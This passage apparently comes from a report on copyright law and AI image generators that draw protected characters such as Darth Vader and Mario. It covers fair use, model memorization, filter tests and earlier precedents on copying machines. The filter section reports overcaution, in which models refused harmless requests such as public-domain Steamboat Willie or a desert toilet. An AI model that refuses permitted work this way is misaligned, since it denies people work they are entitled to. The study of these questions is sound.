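It is also unclear what counts as the "work as a whole" when someone copies a character. A single picture of Vader uses a tiny fraction of a two-hour film but may copy his entire costume. Courts consider the importance of what the defendant took as well as the quantity, so the owner probably has the stronger argument. McKeown also rejected the defense that the mash-up used only five of almost sixty Dr. Seuss books. That approach would give the most prolific authors the least protection.

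### What counts as harm to the market

The fourth factor covers harm to the market for the original and for derivative works that its owner might make or license. It does not cover damage done by criticism. A devastating parody may put people off the original, as a bad review would, but copyright protects only against works that take the original's place. Owners rarely license attacks on their own work, so courts don't recognize a market for such licenses.

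A use without a critical point has no such exemption. Seuss's company had licensed a television series with Muppet-style versions of its characters and a game that combined the Grinch with another company's panda. It didn't matter that the company might never have approved a *Star Trek* book, because an owner can decide to stay out of a market or change its mind later. The makers had aimed their book at the graduation-gift market, where the Seuss original sells every year.

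Courts also consider the effect of "unrestricted and widespread conduct" of the same kind. In the Seuss case, McKeown imagined many unlicensed sequels, including *Oh the Places Yoda'll Go!* This part of the test is a problem for users of image generators because, although one picture of Yoda on a birthday card costs Disney nothing, millions of people can now make one in seconds.

Counting lost license fees as harm is somewhat circular, because an owner can create the market by starting to sell licenses. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for its video generator, Sora. Owners can cite that agreement as evidence of a market for generated pictures of their characters, though it does little to show how many private users would ever pay.

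The outcome can depend on which side must supply the evidence. The owner of *Gone With the Wind* wanted an injunction at an early stage of its case, so it had to show that it would probably win. Birch faulted it for failing to show that Randall's novel would replace authorized sequels, even though one publisher had paid more than a million dollars for the right to publish one. The Ninth Circuit put the burden on the mash-up's makers and rejected their defense partly because they had so little evidence. The case continued, and in August 2021 Judge Sammartino (2021), in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises, L.P. v. ComicMix LLC et al*, denied the makers' motion for reconsideration but also refused to give Seuss's company judgment without a trial.

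### How *Warhol* narrowed transformative use

After the Orbison case, many defendants argued that a new meaning or message was enough to make their use transformative, and some courts came close to agreeing. In 2013 the Second Circuit found that 25 artworks built on someone else's photographs were fair use, largely because they looked and felt so different from the originals. The Supreme Court rejected the broadest version of this argument in 2023, in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*.

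Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later, *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to use the portrait once, as a reference for an illustration by Andy Warhol, who made a series of pictures from it. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put another picture from the series, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a commemorative issue, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that her photograph showed Prince as a vulnerable man while Warhol's picture showed him as an impersonal icon, and that this new meaning made the use transformative.

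The Court ruled seven to two for Goldsmith. Justice Sotomayor wrote that a new meaning is relevant but not enough on its own. A court has to compare the purpose of the particular use with that of the original. Here both pictures were portraits of Prince that a magazine could use to illustrate a story about him. When the purposes are that similar and the use is commercial, the first factor will probably favor the owner unless the defendant has another good reason for copying.

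Sotomayor also distinguished transformative uses from derivative works. A film adaptation of a novel usually adds substantial new expression and meaning, yet the producer still needs the novelist's permission. A transformative use must therefore change the original more than is required to make a derivative work. She contrasted *Orange Prince* with Warhol's paintings of Campbell's soup cans. The label exists to sell soup, while the paintings use it to comment on consumer culture.

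In dissent, Justice Kagan argued that the majority had undervalued what Warhol added and would make it harder for artists to build on earlier work. Her objection has force, since a court that concentrates on where a picture appeared may pay too little attention to the picture itself. But the decision concerned only the first factor and the 2016 magazine license. The Court gave no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the series or whether a museum could show it.

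For characters, the decision mainly hurts commercial users whose pictures are merely amusing or beautiful. The bicycle scene may show Vader in a new way, perhaps as lonely, but if its creator sells it as a poster, it serves the same purpose as the posters Disney licenses. A picture that mocks *Star Wars* remains easier to defend because the artist has a reason to use Vader specifically.

### Fan works

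Fan art and fan fiction use existing characters in new pictures and stories, usually without permission and often without payment. Such work is not automatically legal when nobody makes money from it, though many people assume it is. A noncommercial purpose helps under the first factor, but American law has no general exemption for fans and no equivalent of the European Union's exception for pastiche.

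In the best-known defeat for fan creators, Paramount and CBS sued a group of *Star Trek* fans who had released a free short film, *Prelude to Axanar*, and raised more than $1 million for a feature-length prequel to the original series. In January 2017 a federal judge in Los Angeles, Gary Klausner, held that all four fair use factors went against the filmmakers. They had called the short a "mockumentary", but he found no parody because they had tried hard to stay faithful to *Star Trek*. He also found the project commercial, even though the short was free, because the filmmakers had used the series' popularity to raise money and hoped to advance their careers. A jury would still have had to decide whether ordinary viewers would find the works similar, but the parties settled later that month.

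*Axanar* was an unusually large and professional project, so it is a poor guide to a ten-page story on a free website. Hardly any cases concern such stories, because owners rarely sue over them. Defenders can argue that the stories reinterpret the characters and do not replace any product. The nonprofit Organization for Transformative Works, which runs a large fan fiction archive, takes this view of much fan work. It joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2019), a digital rights group, in a brief supporting the makers of the Seuss mash-up, who lost on appeal. Marcus's warning about uncritical retellings suggests that a story which simply continues an author's world is harder to defend than one that criticizes it.

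Whether an owner tolerates a use is separate from whether the use is fair. Owners have reasons to tolerate fan work, since suing fans is expensive and makes a company look bad, while fan work keeps people interested in a series between releases. Some owners publish rules for fan work. In 2016 Paramount and CBS said they would not object to amateur *Star Trek* films that met a list of conditions, including a 15-minute limit on each part and a $50,000 limit on fundraising. Such rules are conditional promises and do not determine what fair use would allow without them. An owner that stays silent keeps its rights. Under a 2014 Supreme Court decision about the film *Raging Bull*, delay alone does not defeat a claim for damages if the owner sues within the three-year limitation period.

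An AI company can't infer much from the amount of fan art online about what studios will tolerate from it. A studio may ignore a teenager's drawing of Spider-Man and still object to a subscription service that produces thousands of such drawings an hour.

### The user's defense and the provider's

Courts judge fair use one use at a time. After *Warhol*, displaying a picture in a gallery can be fair even if printing it on a magazine cover is not. A generated picture may involve a longer series of uses, from the copies made during training to the output, the user's post and someone else's T-shirt. A defense for one use does not automatically cover the others.

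Suppose a user generates a picture of an exhausted Elsa, chained to a desk labeled "*Frozen 9*", to mock Disney's reliance on sequels. The user's purpose is to criticize, while the provider's is to sell image generation, whether the user wants satire or a birthday banner. If the law treats the provider as a copier, a court could therefore find the user's conduct fair and the provider's unfair. The court could also consider how the whole service affects the market, not only the effect of this one picture.

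If the user alone made the copy, the provider has a stronger defense. It could be liable only for the user's infringement, and a user whose use of the character is fair has not infringed.

Some argue that the provider should share the user's defense in either situation because it is in much the same position as an illustrator hired by a satirist. On this view, a right to parody is of little use to people who can't draw if nobody may help them. Courts have also let commercial helpers rely on an author's purpose. The defendant in the *Gone With the Wind* case was Randall's publisher, Houghton Mifflin, and 2 Live Crew's record company was sued along with the group. When the Supreme Court considered the makers of home video recorders in 1984, it looked at whether viewers' recordings were fair.

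The comparison with Houghton Mifflin is incomplete, because the publisher knew what Randall's book was for and chose to publish it, whereas a provider usually sees only a short prompt. Copy shops that produced course packs for students made a similar argument in the 1990s and lost, because courts judged the shops' own commercial copying. A sensible compromise would let a provider rely on the user's purpose when an owner sues over a particular picture. That wouldn't help much against a studio that challenges the whole service, because the provider would then have to justify the ordinary requests too, most of which are probably not parodies.

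### What the training rulings leave open

Two rulings from June 2025 are often cited as fair use victories for AI companies. Both concern training on books, and the absence of infringing output was important in both.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was highly transformative and fair, though he did not excuse the company's collection of pirated copies. The authors who sued had not claimed that Claude, Anthropic's model, gave users infringing copies of their books, and Anthropic had filters to prevent it. Alsup wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

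Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit brought by thirteen authors. In tests, Meta's Llama models reproduced no more than 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract them. The authors lost mainly because they had offered too little evidence of market harm. Chhabria thought that in many other cases a flood of AI-written books could harm the market for books written by people, even if no AI-written book was similar enough to infringe. Alsup had rejected that theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write creates competition for authors. The *Kadrey* decision covered only the thirteen authors, and neither ruling binds other judges.

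A studio suing over its characters can show the generated pictures next to its own, which is evidence these authors lacked. Even if a court found the training fair, it would still have to decide whether each kind of output was fair too.

The U.S. Copyright Office took a similar approach in its May 2025 pre-publication report on generative AI training, concluding that some training would be fair and some would not. It also said that the amount copied in training should count less heavily against a company whose filters effectively prevent its model from producing protected material. A company whose tool draws Mario on request would find it hard to benefit from that reasoning. The report is advice, and courts can disagree with it.

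### Three uses

A user who generates a picture of Homer Simpson asleep at a colleague's desk and sends it to four co-workers as a private joke probably has a good fair use defense. The picture takes the whole character and doesn't comment on *The Simpsons*, but nobody is selling anything, and it is unlikely to replace a licensed product. In a footnote to the Orbison decision, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a work with minimal distribution has less need to comment on the original. The owner could reply that millions of people send such pictures. A studio is unlikely to sue over this one, so a court may never decide the question.

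A political image is a harder case. Suppose a campaign volunteer posts a picture of a senator as Darth Vader. Copyright law would treat this as satire because the target is the senator. Political speech is not exempt from the four factors, and in 2010 a federal court in California ruled against a Senate candidate who had rewritten two Don Henley songs to mock his opponents. The volunteer can argue that the post is noncommercial, that Vader is a widely understood symbol of tyranny and that Disney wouldn't license attack ads anyway. These arguments are decent, but they would be stronger if the picture used only a suggestion of the helmet or also made a point about *Star Wars*. A picture of Mickey Mouse lobbying Congress for longer copyright terms would be easier to defend, because Disney and its character are part of the subject.

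Someone who sells a T-shirt of Vader in sunglasses has the weakest case for fair use. The use is commercial, the design shows most of the character, and the shirt competes directly with licensed merchandise. Adding sunglasses does little to help the seller's case, because licensed designs also add something new.

In 2014 the Seventh Circuit held that a T-shirt mocking the mayor of Madison, Wisconsin, made fair use of a photograph of him. The shirt's makers had removed so much of the photograph that little remained except the outline of his face and a hint of his smile. The seller of the Vader shirt, by contrast, has added one joke and kept nearly everything that makes people want to buy a picture of Vader.

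## How a model comes to draw a character

The picture of Darth Vader in the first example request did not exist until someone typed the prompt, yet his helmet and cape match the films. Knowing how the generator came to draw them helps in deciding who copied them. Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Some newer ones build a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. Both kinds learn from captioned pictures.

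### From noise to a picture

A developer starts with a very large collection of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. Stable Diffusion learned from 160 million, as Nasr, Hayes and colleagues reported in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). Training repeats one small exercise an enormous number of times:

1. The software takes a picture, perhaps a film still with the caption "Darth Vader on a starship", and mixes in random noise that looks like static on an old television. The amount varies from a light dusting to almost pure static.
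2. A text encoder, which is a separate model, turns the caption into numbers that represent its meaning.
3. The diffusion model receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption's numbers, and predicts the noise.
4. The software compares the prediction with the noise it really added. It then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the error.

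The noisy picture equals √a times the original plus √(1 − a) times the noise, where a is 1 for a clean picture and 0 for pure static. The error is the squared difference between the actual noise and the model's prediction of it. Subtracting the noise recovers the original, so predicting the noise amounts to predicting the original. When static hides nearly everything, the caption is almost the only clue to what the picture shows. If the caption mentions Darth Vader, the model predicts the noise more accurately when its parameters reflect what Vader looks like.

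To generate a picture, the software puts the user's prompt in place of the caption and starts from pure noise. The model predicts the noise, the software removes some of it, and the two steps repeat, often about 50 times. A different random start gives a different picture for the same prompt. Video models do much the same for a sequence of frames. The system doesn't search a folder of film stills at any point.

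### Why characters are easier to reproduce than single pictures

According to *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), a powerful enough model with perfect training would only reproduce its training pictures, because that minimizes the error. Real models also produce new pictures, probably in part because they have too few parameters to memorize every training picture. Stable Diffusion had 890 million parameters, or fewer than six per training picture, so it had to rely on patterns that many pictures share.

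The model still memorized a few pictures. Nasr and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data and generated 500 images from each. Every image began from different noise, so the 500 should have differed. When at least ten were almost identical, the researchers suspected a memorized picture and compared it with the original. They found 109 near-copies, or about one for every 3,200 of the pictures most likely to be memorized. Most were of pictures that appeared at least 100 times in the training data. Google's larger Imagen model produced 23 near-copies from only 1,000 captions. *TACO* (2026) notes that specific captions also make memorization more likely, because they tie a picture more closely to the words that retrieve it.

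These counts are a poor measure of a model's ability to draw characters, because the study looked only for near-copies of particular training pictures. Stable Diffusion could produce a recognizable photograph of Barack Obama, but the researchers did not count it because it matched no single training picture. They would not have counted a new picture of Vader either, though it could well infringe.

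A model can draw a character on request without having memorized any single picture of it. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag named this the Snoopy problem in 2023. A thousand pictures of Snoopy differ in pose and background, but nearly all show the same white dog with black ears and have "Snoopy" in the caption. The model therefore learns to link the name to the dog rather than to any particular pose or background. By contrast, when a painting appears only once or twice in the training data, generators usually produce a loose imitation of it.

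Models learn most readily the features of a character that stay the same from picture to picture. Courts look for these same features when they apply the Ninth Circuit's character test. Sag points out that a recognizable sketch can be enough to infringe a character, whereas infringing a literary work takes much closer copying.

### How often characters appear

The best-known early tests, from January 2024, are in Marcus and Southen's *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*. They typed short prompts into Midjourney v6 and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and got recognizable characters they had not named. In Midjourney, the single word "screencap" returned images that closely resembled film frames. They collected hundreds of examples in two weeks, and Marcus noted that a journalist at Tom's Hardware had already broadly replicated the results. But they did not record how many prompts failed, so their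 tests don't show how often this happens.

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* tested how often 50 popular characters appeared in generated images, using an OpenAI vision model to identify them. With the open model Playground v2.5, about 60% of the characters appeared when the prompt gave the name and about 48% when it gave only a 60-word description. Among single-word prompts, the most effective were generally words that often appear with a character's name in the captions of LAION, a large public dataset. This is good evidence that the likeness comes from the pairing of captions and pictures in training.

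*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 image models in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. The researchers work for Sony, which owns many characters and so has an interest in the subject. Recognizable content appeared in about half of the attempts that gave a name and in 27 to 28% of those that gave only a description. Without a name, superheroes and villains still appeared in nearly half of the attempts, while other cartoon characters and video game characters appeared in a little over a quarter.

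The models differed widely. These are overall results for eight of them, including the prompts about logos and celebrities:

| Model | Prompts refused | Attempts that gave recognizable content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% |
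| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, run locally | 0% | 44% |

The rates are rough because the model that judged the pictures was right only 68% of the time on a labeled test set. It tended to flag protected content where there was none, so the true rates may be lower. Another AI model also wrote each description to fit a particular subject, and the one for Wonder Woman mentions a tiara, a lasso and an Amazonian heritage. The 27 to 28% therefore doesn't measure how often an ordinary user gets a protected character by accident.

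The evidence on current video models is mostly anecdotal. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in autumn 2025, a user asked for a "photorealistic raccoon" and got a convincing imitation of Marvel's Rocket Raccoon, according to eWeek's *Sora 2 Can Generate Pikachu and Other Copyrighted Characters*. *Beasts* tested an older video model, VideoFusion, which drew about 28 of the paper's 50 characters when given their names.

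### What filters can and can't do

The simplest filter blocks the prompt, usually because it contains a name on a list. Hoag and colleagues found that Amazon's two models and Runway's model refused about 80% of prompts that gave a name, or nearly all when prompts about logos are excluded. They refused descriptions much less often. The researchers could not tell whether a refusal came from a check on the prompt or on the finished picture, so the figures measure each company's filters as a whole.

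Blocking also stops lawful requests. OpenAI tightened Sora 2's filters after complaints, and 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reported that the tool then refused even public-domain characters such as Steamboat Willie. Marcus and Southen mention a friend who asked Microsoft's Bing for a toilet in a sun-baked desert and got an unsafe-content warning. In tests for *MangaFlow* (2026), a system that turns stories into comics, copyright restrictions in Google's Nano Banana left some stories unfinished.

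Hoag and colleagues tried only prompts that aimed at recognizable content, so it is unclear how often image models wrongly refuse harmless requests for characters. *OVERT* (2025) assembled 4,600 harmless prompts to measure wrongful refusals by image models across nine categories of safety risk. A comparable test for characters would need to include public-domain figures and parodies.

Some providers rewrite the prompt instead of refusing it. In the *Beasts* tests, rewriting prompts with instructions taken from DALL·E reduced the number of characters that appeared from about 30 of 50 to 14. Some still appeared because a rewritten prompt can still describe the character. One for Mario drops his name but keeps the red shirt, blue overalls, bushy mustache and red cap. The researchers also added a negative prompt, which lists things the software should avoid. With the character's name and typical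 keywords on that list, only about four characters appeared, and the pictures still matched the general request, such as a plumber or a cartoon mouse. The method assumes that the provider can work out which character the user has in mind. It was less effective for video, where about 11 characters remained.

Prompt rewriting may explain why DALL·E 3 refused few prompts in the Sony tests but still produced relatively little recognizable content, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that a provider has weak filters.

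A developer can also try to remove a character from the model by changing its parameters, or block the relevant signals inside the model while it runs. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on everyday concepts such as horses and castles. The most thorough method let the concept return in 3.5% of indirect prompts but scored 18 out of 100 for preserving related concepts. After it removed horses, the model could no longer draw a proper donkey. A gentler method scored 85 for preservation but let the concept return in 24.5% of indirect prompts. The paper also proves, under stated assumptions, that the unavoidable damage grows in proportion to the overlap between concepts inside the model.

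They did not test characters, but Mickey Mouse presumably overlaps with other cartoon mice in the same way. Smaller experiments suggest that removal can work up to a point. After researchers removed Mickey from one model, an image classifier labeled none of the new pictures as Mickey, according to *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (2025). In *Unlearn in Context* (2026), an improved method lowered the score for Mario's identity from 11.03 to 6.00. A provider that rents another company's model may not have the access needed to change its parameters.

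The last option is to check the output before the user receives it. This should catch a character however the user asked for it, but the checker has to be accurate. According to Hoag and colleagues' summary of *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025), the models tested generally caught more than 80% of the protected characters, but fewer than 60% of their alarms were correct.

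*Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (Chowdhury and Tonmoy, 2026) tested a system that compares video frames with a library of reference pictures. The system flagged 138 of 139 videos made from copyrighted pictures and cleared all 112 others. However, a different video model made those 112, so the system may partly have been telling the two generators apart. The test covered only 50 subjects, and the researchers say the system can't judge infringement or fair use. To handle Mickey correctly, a checker would have to distinguish his 1928 design from later ones.

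*Generative AI's end-run around copyright won't be resolved by the courts* calls the similarity of outputs "easily fixable". The 2026 figures support this for requests that name a famous character, but not for requests that only describe one. A provider that lets named requests through has probably chosen not to stop them. Even a company that tries to block characters can miss some. Warner Bros. Discovery found *Rick and Morty* characters on Sora despite Sora's filters, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood's Uneasy Alliance With AI*. Whether the ability to filter makes a provider liable is a separate legal question.

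### Whether the model contains a copy

If a trained model is itself a copy of protected works, a company could infringe by distributing the model, even if no user ever asked it to draw Vader. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in fixed form and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device".

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that memorized works are in the model. By their definition, a model has memorized a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that work from the model. They call the appearance of such a copy in an output "a symptom of memorization in the model, not its cause". In their view, the prompt only brings out what the parameters already hold. It doesn't matter that parameters look nothing like a picture, since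 the numbers in a compressed photo file don't either. They accept that models also generalize and that not all learning is memorization.

Critics reply that a model is not an archive. Six parameters can't store a picture, nobody can simply open the model and pull out a particular image, and it took 175 million attempts to find 109 near-copies. Some also object to treating a technical finding as a legal one, as the title of *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) suggests. These are good reasons to think that most training pictures are not in the model, but they are weaker arguments about the 109 near-copies.

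A model that reliably draws Mario may not have memorized any one picture of him, so it could fall outside Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization. But anyone can use a machine to reproduce his design from the model, and Nintendo could argue that this is enough to make the model a copy under the statute. An AI developer could reply that the ability to draw Mario doesn't make a model a copy of him, any more than it makes an illustrator one. That comparison is limited, though, because a company can't duplicate and sell an illustrator's memory as it can a model file.

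A leading American ruling on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on came early in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and two other companies, arguing among other things that Stable Diffusion contains copies of their works. They cited research on recovering training pictures and quoted a boast by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick refused to dismiss their copyright claims. He held that a work could be in the model as a mathematical representation, and that the change of medium did not defeat the claims at that stage.

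The ruling found only that the artists' account was plausible, and they still had to prove it. Stability's boast would require compressing images 50,000 to one, far more than ordinary image files do, so it is better evidence of how the company promoted its product than of what the file contains. European courts have given conflicting answers to the same question.

### Who supplied the character in the three requests

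In the Darth Vader request, the user gave a name and a scene but didn't describe his helmet or cape. Those details came from the films through the model's parameters. The output shows Vader rather than another villain because the user named him, and how the model works doesn't settle whether naming him or supplying his appearance counts as making the copy. If the provider rents its model, someone else's training put Vader in the parameters, and the provider ran the model and chose the filters.

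When the user asked for an archaeologist with a whip and a fedora, the model supplied the rest of the character's look, most likely because those words so often appear with Indiana Jones in training captions. The user did not choose Indiana Jones in any ordinary sense. But a user who writes a longer prompt listing a character's features probably has that character in mind, and has supplied some of the expression too.

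Chowdhury and Tonmoy distinguish likeness that a model memorized in training from likeness taken from a reference image the user uploads. In one common method, the software adds noise to the uploaded picture and then removes it, guided by the prompt. The more noise it adds, the more the model fills in and the less closely the output follows the upload. A new pose often shows details that the upload did not, such as the back of a costume. If the output gets those details right and the prompt did not mention them, they probably came from the model, and the copyright owner could use them to show that the provider's system supplied part of the character.

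## How courts treated earlier copying and drawing tools

An AI provider whose tool draws Darth Vader can argue that it only supplied a drawing tool and, like a pencil maker, isn't liable for what people draw with it. No court appears to have ruled on that argument for pencils or for ordinary drawing software such as Photoshop. Copyright owners sue the artist instead. The closest precedents concern copying machines, businesses that copy for customers, and a computer game whose makers compared their product to a pencil.

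These cases raise different legal questions, and an AI company could win on one and lose on another. Copyright owners who sued copy shops and print-on-demand companies argued that the business itself had made the copies. The studios that sued over the video recorder tried to hold its manufacturer liable for copies that viewers made. In Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, authorizing someone else's infringement is a separate wrong, so courts there asked whether supplying a machine amounted to authorization.

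### Copy shops

American professors used to assign chapters from many books, and copy shops bound the chapters into packets for students. In *Basic Books, Inc. v. Kinko's Graphics Corp.* (1991), eight publishers sued Kinko's in federal court in New York for copying 12 excerpts without permission and selling them in these packets. The excerpts were 14 to 110 pages long, and professors had chosen them. Judge Constance Baker Motley ordered Kinko's to pay the publishers $510,000 plus legal fees.

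Kinko's argued that the copying was educational. Motley agreed that the students' use was educational but held that the company's use was commercial. Kinko's also claimed to have acted only as the colleges' agent. Motley rejected this because the company asked professors for their reading lists, offered them discounts and advertised its expertise in obtaining copyright permissions.

Many copy shops then began to ask publishers for permission. James Smith, who owned a shop in Ann Arbor, Michigan, said in speeches and advertisements that Motley was wrong. Three publishers sued him, and he lost by eight votes to five in the Sixth Circuit's *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996). His shop had copied between 5% and 30% of each of six books. Judge David Nelson left open whether students could lawfully have made the same copies themselves, but wrote that even if they could,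 businesses that copied for profit could not "stand in the shoes of their customers". The court found Smith's view of fair use reasonable enough that his infringement wasn't willful, and it sent the damages back for reconsideration.

In dissent, Chief Judge Boyce Martin thought it shouldn't matter who operates the photocopier. He asked whether a professor would have to pay publishers because an hourly-wage teaching assistant had made the copies. Judge Gilbert Merritt added that the law has no reason to discourage people from hiring others to copy for them. These are good objections, and they also support letting a provider share a parodist's defense.

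The two rulings make it hard for a provider to escape liability just by showing that the user chose the character, because the shops lost even though the professors had chosen every page. But nobody in either case disputed that the shop had made the copies, since its employees ran the machines. An AI company's employees normally don't see the prompt, and American courts have treated automated systems differently in cases such as *Netcom* and *Cartoon Network*.

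### Self-service photocopiers

Courts in two countries have disagreed about whether a copier's owner is liable when customers operate it themselves. The Australian case began as a test by the Australian Copyright Council, which represents creators. The council had a graduate, Paul Brennan, copy pages from a book by Frank Moorhouse in the University of New South Wales library. According to Computerworld's *AFACT tactics have origins in 1975 UNSW library case*, Moorhouse didn't know about the plan but later joined the lawsuit.

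In *University of New South Wales v Moorhouse* (1975), the High Court of Australia held that the university had authorized copyright infringement on its photocopiers. Justice Gibbs said that a person who controls a machine authorizes infringement by making it available with reason to suspect that people will infringe with it, and not taking reasonable steps to prevent this. The university had supplied both the books and the copiers, and its notices did not explain the legal limits well enough. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *University of NSW v Moorhouse* (1975) notes that Parliament later amended the law so that a library which displays a suitable notice near its copier is not taken to authorize infringement.

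The Supreme Court of Canada took the opposite view in *CCH v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004). Legal publishers had sued the Law Society, which regulates Ontario's lawyers, over copying at its library in Toronto. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin held that letting people use a copier doesn't authorize them to infringe copyright, because courts should presume that the permission covers only lawful copying. She found no evidence that anyone had used the copiers unlawfully, and the Law Society had little control over its patrons. She declined to follow the Australian decision because she thought it favored copyright owners too much.

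The same library's staff copied material for lawyers on request. McLachlin held that this was lawful too, because it served legal research and the library did not run the service for profit. Unlike Smith's shop, a nonprofit library in Canada could therefore rely on its users' purpose to justify the copying.

An AI company would have trouble under the Australian test. It has good reason to suspect that users will ask for famous characters, and it can do far more than post a notice, since it can check every prompt and output. It also resembles a library that supplies both the copier and the books, because its model already contains what is needed to draw the character. The Canadian presumption helps an AI company more, though the Law Society's copier only reproduced pages that a lawyer had put on the glass.

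### Tape decks and video recorders

A manufacturer usually has no control over a machine after selling it. This mattered in *CBS Songs v. Amstrad* (1988), which reached the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. Amstrad sold a stereo with two cassette decks that could copy one tape onto another at high speed. Its advertising told buyers they could copy their favorite cassettes, but a footnote warned that some recordings required permission.

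The record companies lost. Lord Templeman said that Amstrad had given buyers the power to copy but had not claimed to give them the right to do so. Unlike the Australian university, Amstrad couldn't control what buyers did after the sale. He also held that advertising to the general public did not make Amstrad responsible for what a particular buyer later copied. He reached these conclusions while accepting that a great deal of home taping was illegal.

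The leading American case is *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984). Universal and Disney, which later led the first studio suit against Midjourney, sued to hold Sony liable when viewers recorded television programs on its Betamax video recorder. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five votes to four.

Justice John Paul Stevens borrowed a rule from patent law that protects sellers of ordinary goods even if some buyers use them to infringe. He wrote that a maker of copying equipment is not liable merely for selling it if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, points out that Stevens stated the rule in three ways within three sentences. The other two versions sound more demanding because they refer to products "widely used" for legitimate purposes and to "commercially significant"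 lawful uses.

Stevens found two substantial lawful uses. The first was recording programs whose owners didn't object. These owners included the major sports leagues and the children's television host Fred Rogers, who liked the idea of families watching his show together at a convenient time. The second was recording a program without permission to watch it later, which the U.S. Supreme Court held was fair use. In dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun objected that almost any copying machine is "capable" of some substantial lawful use.

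An image generator should easily pass the Betamax test, because people can use it to make many pictures that contain no protected character. But the test concerns liability for other people's copying, so it does not protect a company that a court treats as the copier. The Supreme Court has also revised the law on suppliers since *Betamax*, in *Grokster* (2005) and *Cox* (2026).

Two of Stevens's other reasons don't apply well to AI generators. He noted that Sony's only contact with its customers was at the moment of sale, but an AI provider runs every request on its own computers. He also distinguished Sony from the losing film company in *Kalem* (1911), which had supplied the infringing work itself. Television stations supplied what viewers recorded on a Betamax, but a generator can produce a new *Star Wars* scene itself.

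A model that people download and run at home is closer to the tape deck, because its developer can't see or stop what they make. But unlike a blank cassette, which contains no songs, the model can draw Darth Vader without any further material from the user.

### Marvel and the makers of *City of Heroes*

The pencil argument came up directly in a dispute over *City of Heroes*, an online game that Cryptic Studios developed and NCSoft published in 2004. Players designed their own superheroes from a large menu of costumes, physical features and powers, and played alongside thousands of other people. Some combinations closely resembled Marvel's characters.

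Marvel sued both companies in November 2004. Patent Arcade (2005), a blog about video game law, lists Captain America, Wolverine, the Incredible Hulk and Iron Man among the characters at issue. Marvel alleged that the companies had infringed its copyrights directly and were also liable for infringement by players. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, Marvel pointed out that the characters were created on the companies' servers, even though players designed them. A copyright owner could make the same argument about any online image generator.

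The companies asked Judge Gary Klausner to dismiss Marvel's suit, arguing that if their tool was illegal, the pencil should be too (Bramwell, *Federal Judge dismisses several claims in City of Heroes lawsuit*). His order of March 9, 2005 did not settle that question. He allowed all the copyright claims to continue because Marvel had alleged what the rules required at that stage. Scrivener's Error's *Move Along, Superheroes* (2005) explains that Marvel did not yet have to identify every infringement. Klausner dismissed six of the eleven claims, five of which concerned trademarks, mostly because players weren't using the characters' names in commerce.

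Both sides said they were pleased. In a press release, NCsoft (2005) quoted Klausner's statement that nobody disputed the game's "substantial non-infringing use" and that selling such products generally does not lead to contributory liability. Marvel's general counsel replied that the judge had upheld every copyright claim, according to Pinsent Masons' *Marvel struggles in lawsuit over superhero game*. Both descriptions were accurate. The Betamax rule protects sellers, but NCsoft also operated the game after selling it, and Klausner wrote that a system operator contributes to infringement if it knows of specific infringing material and fails to remove it.

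#### The look-alikes that Marvel made

Marvel's complaint included eight screenshots as evidence of infringement by players. At least three showed characters that Marvel's own side had created, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Judge Klausner struck the exhibits showing these characters from the complaint as "false and sham". A copy that the owner makes or authorizes doesn't infringe, so these exhibits showed only what the tool could do, not that any player had broken the law.

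An AI company could use this ruling against a studio whose lawyers typed the prompts for the pictures in its complaint. Midjourney's defenses against Warner Bros. already include a related claim, that the studio itself contributed to one or more of the images, according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* (2026).

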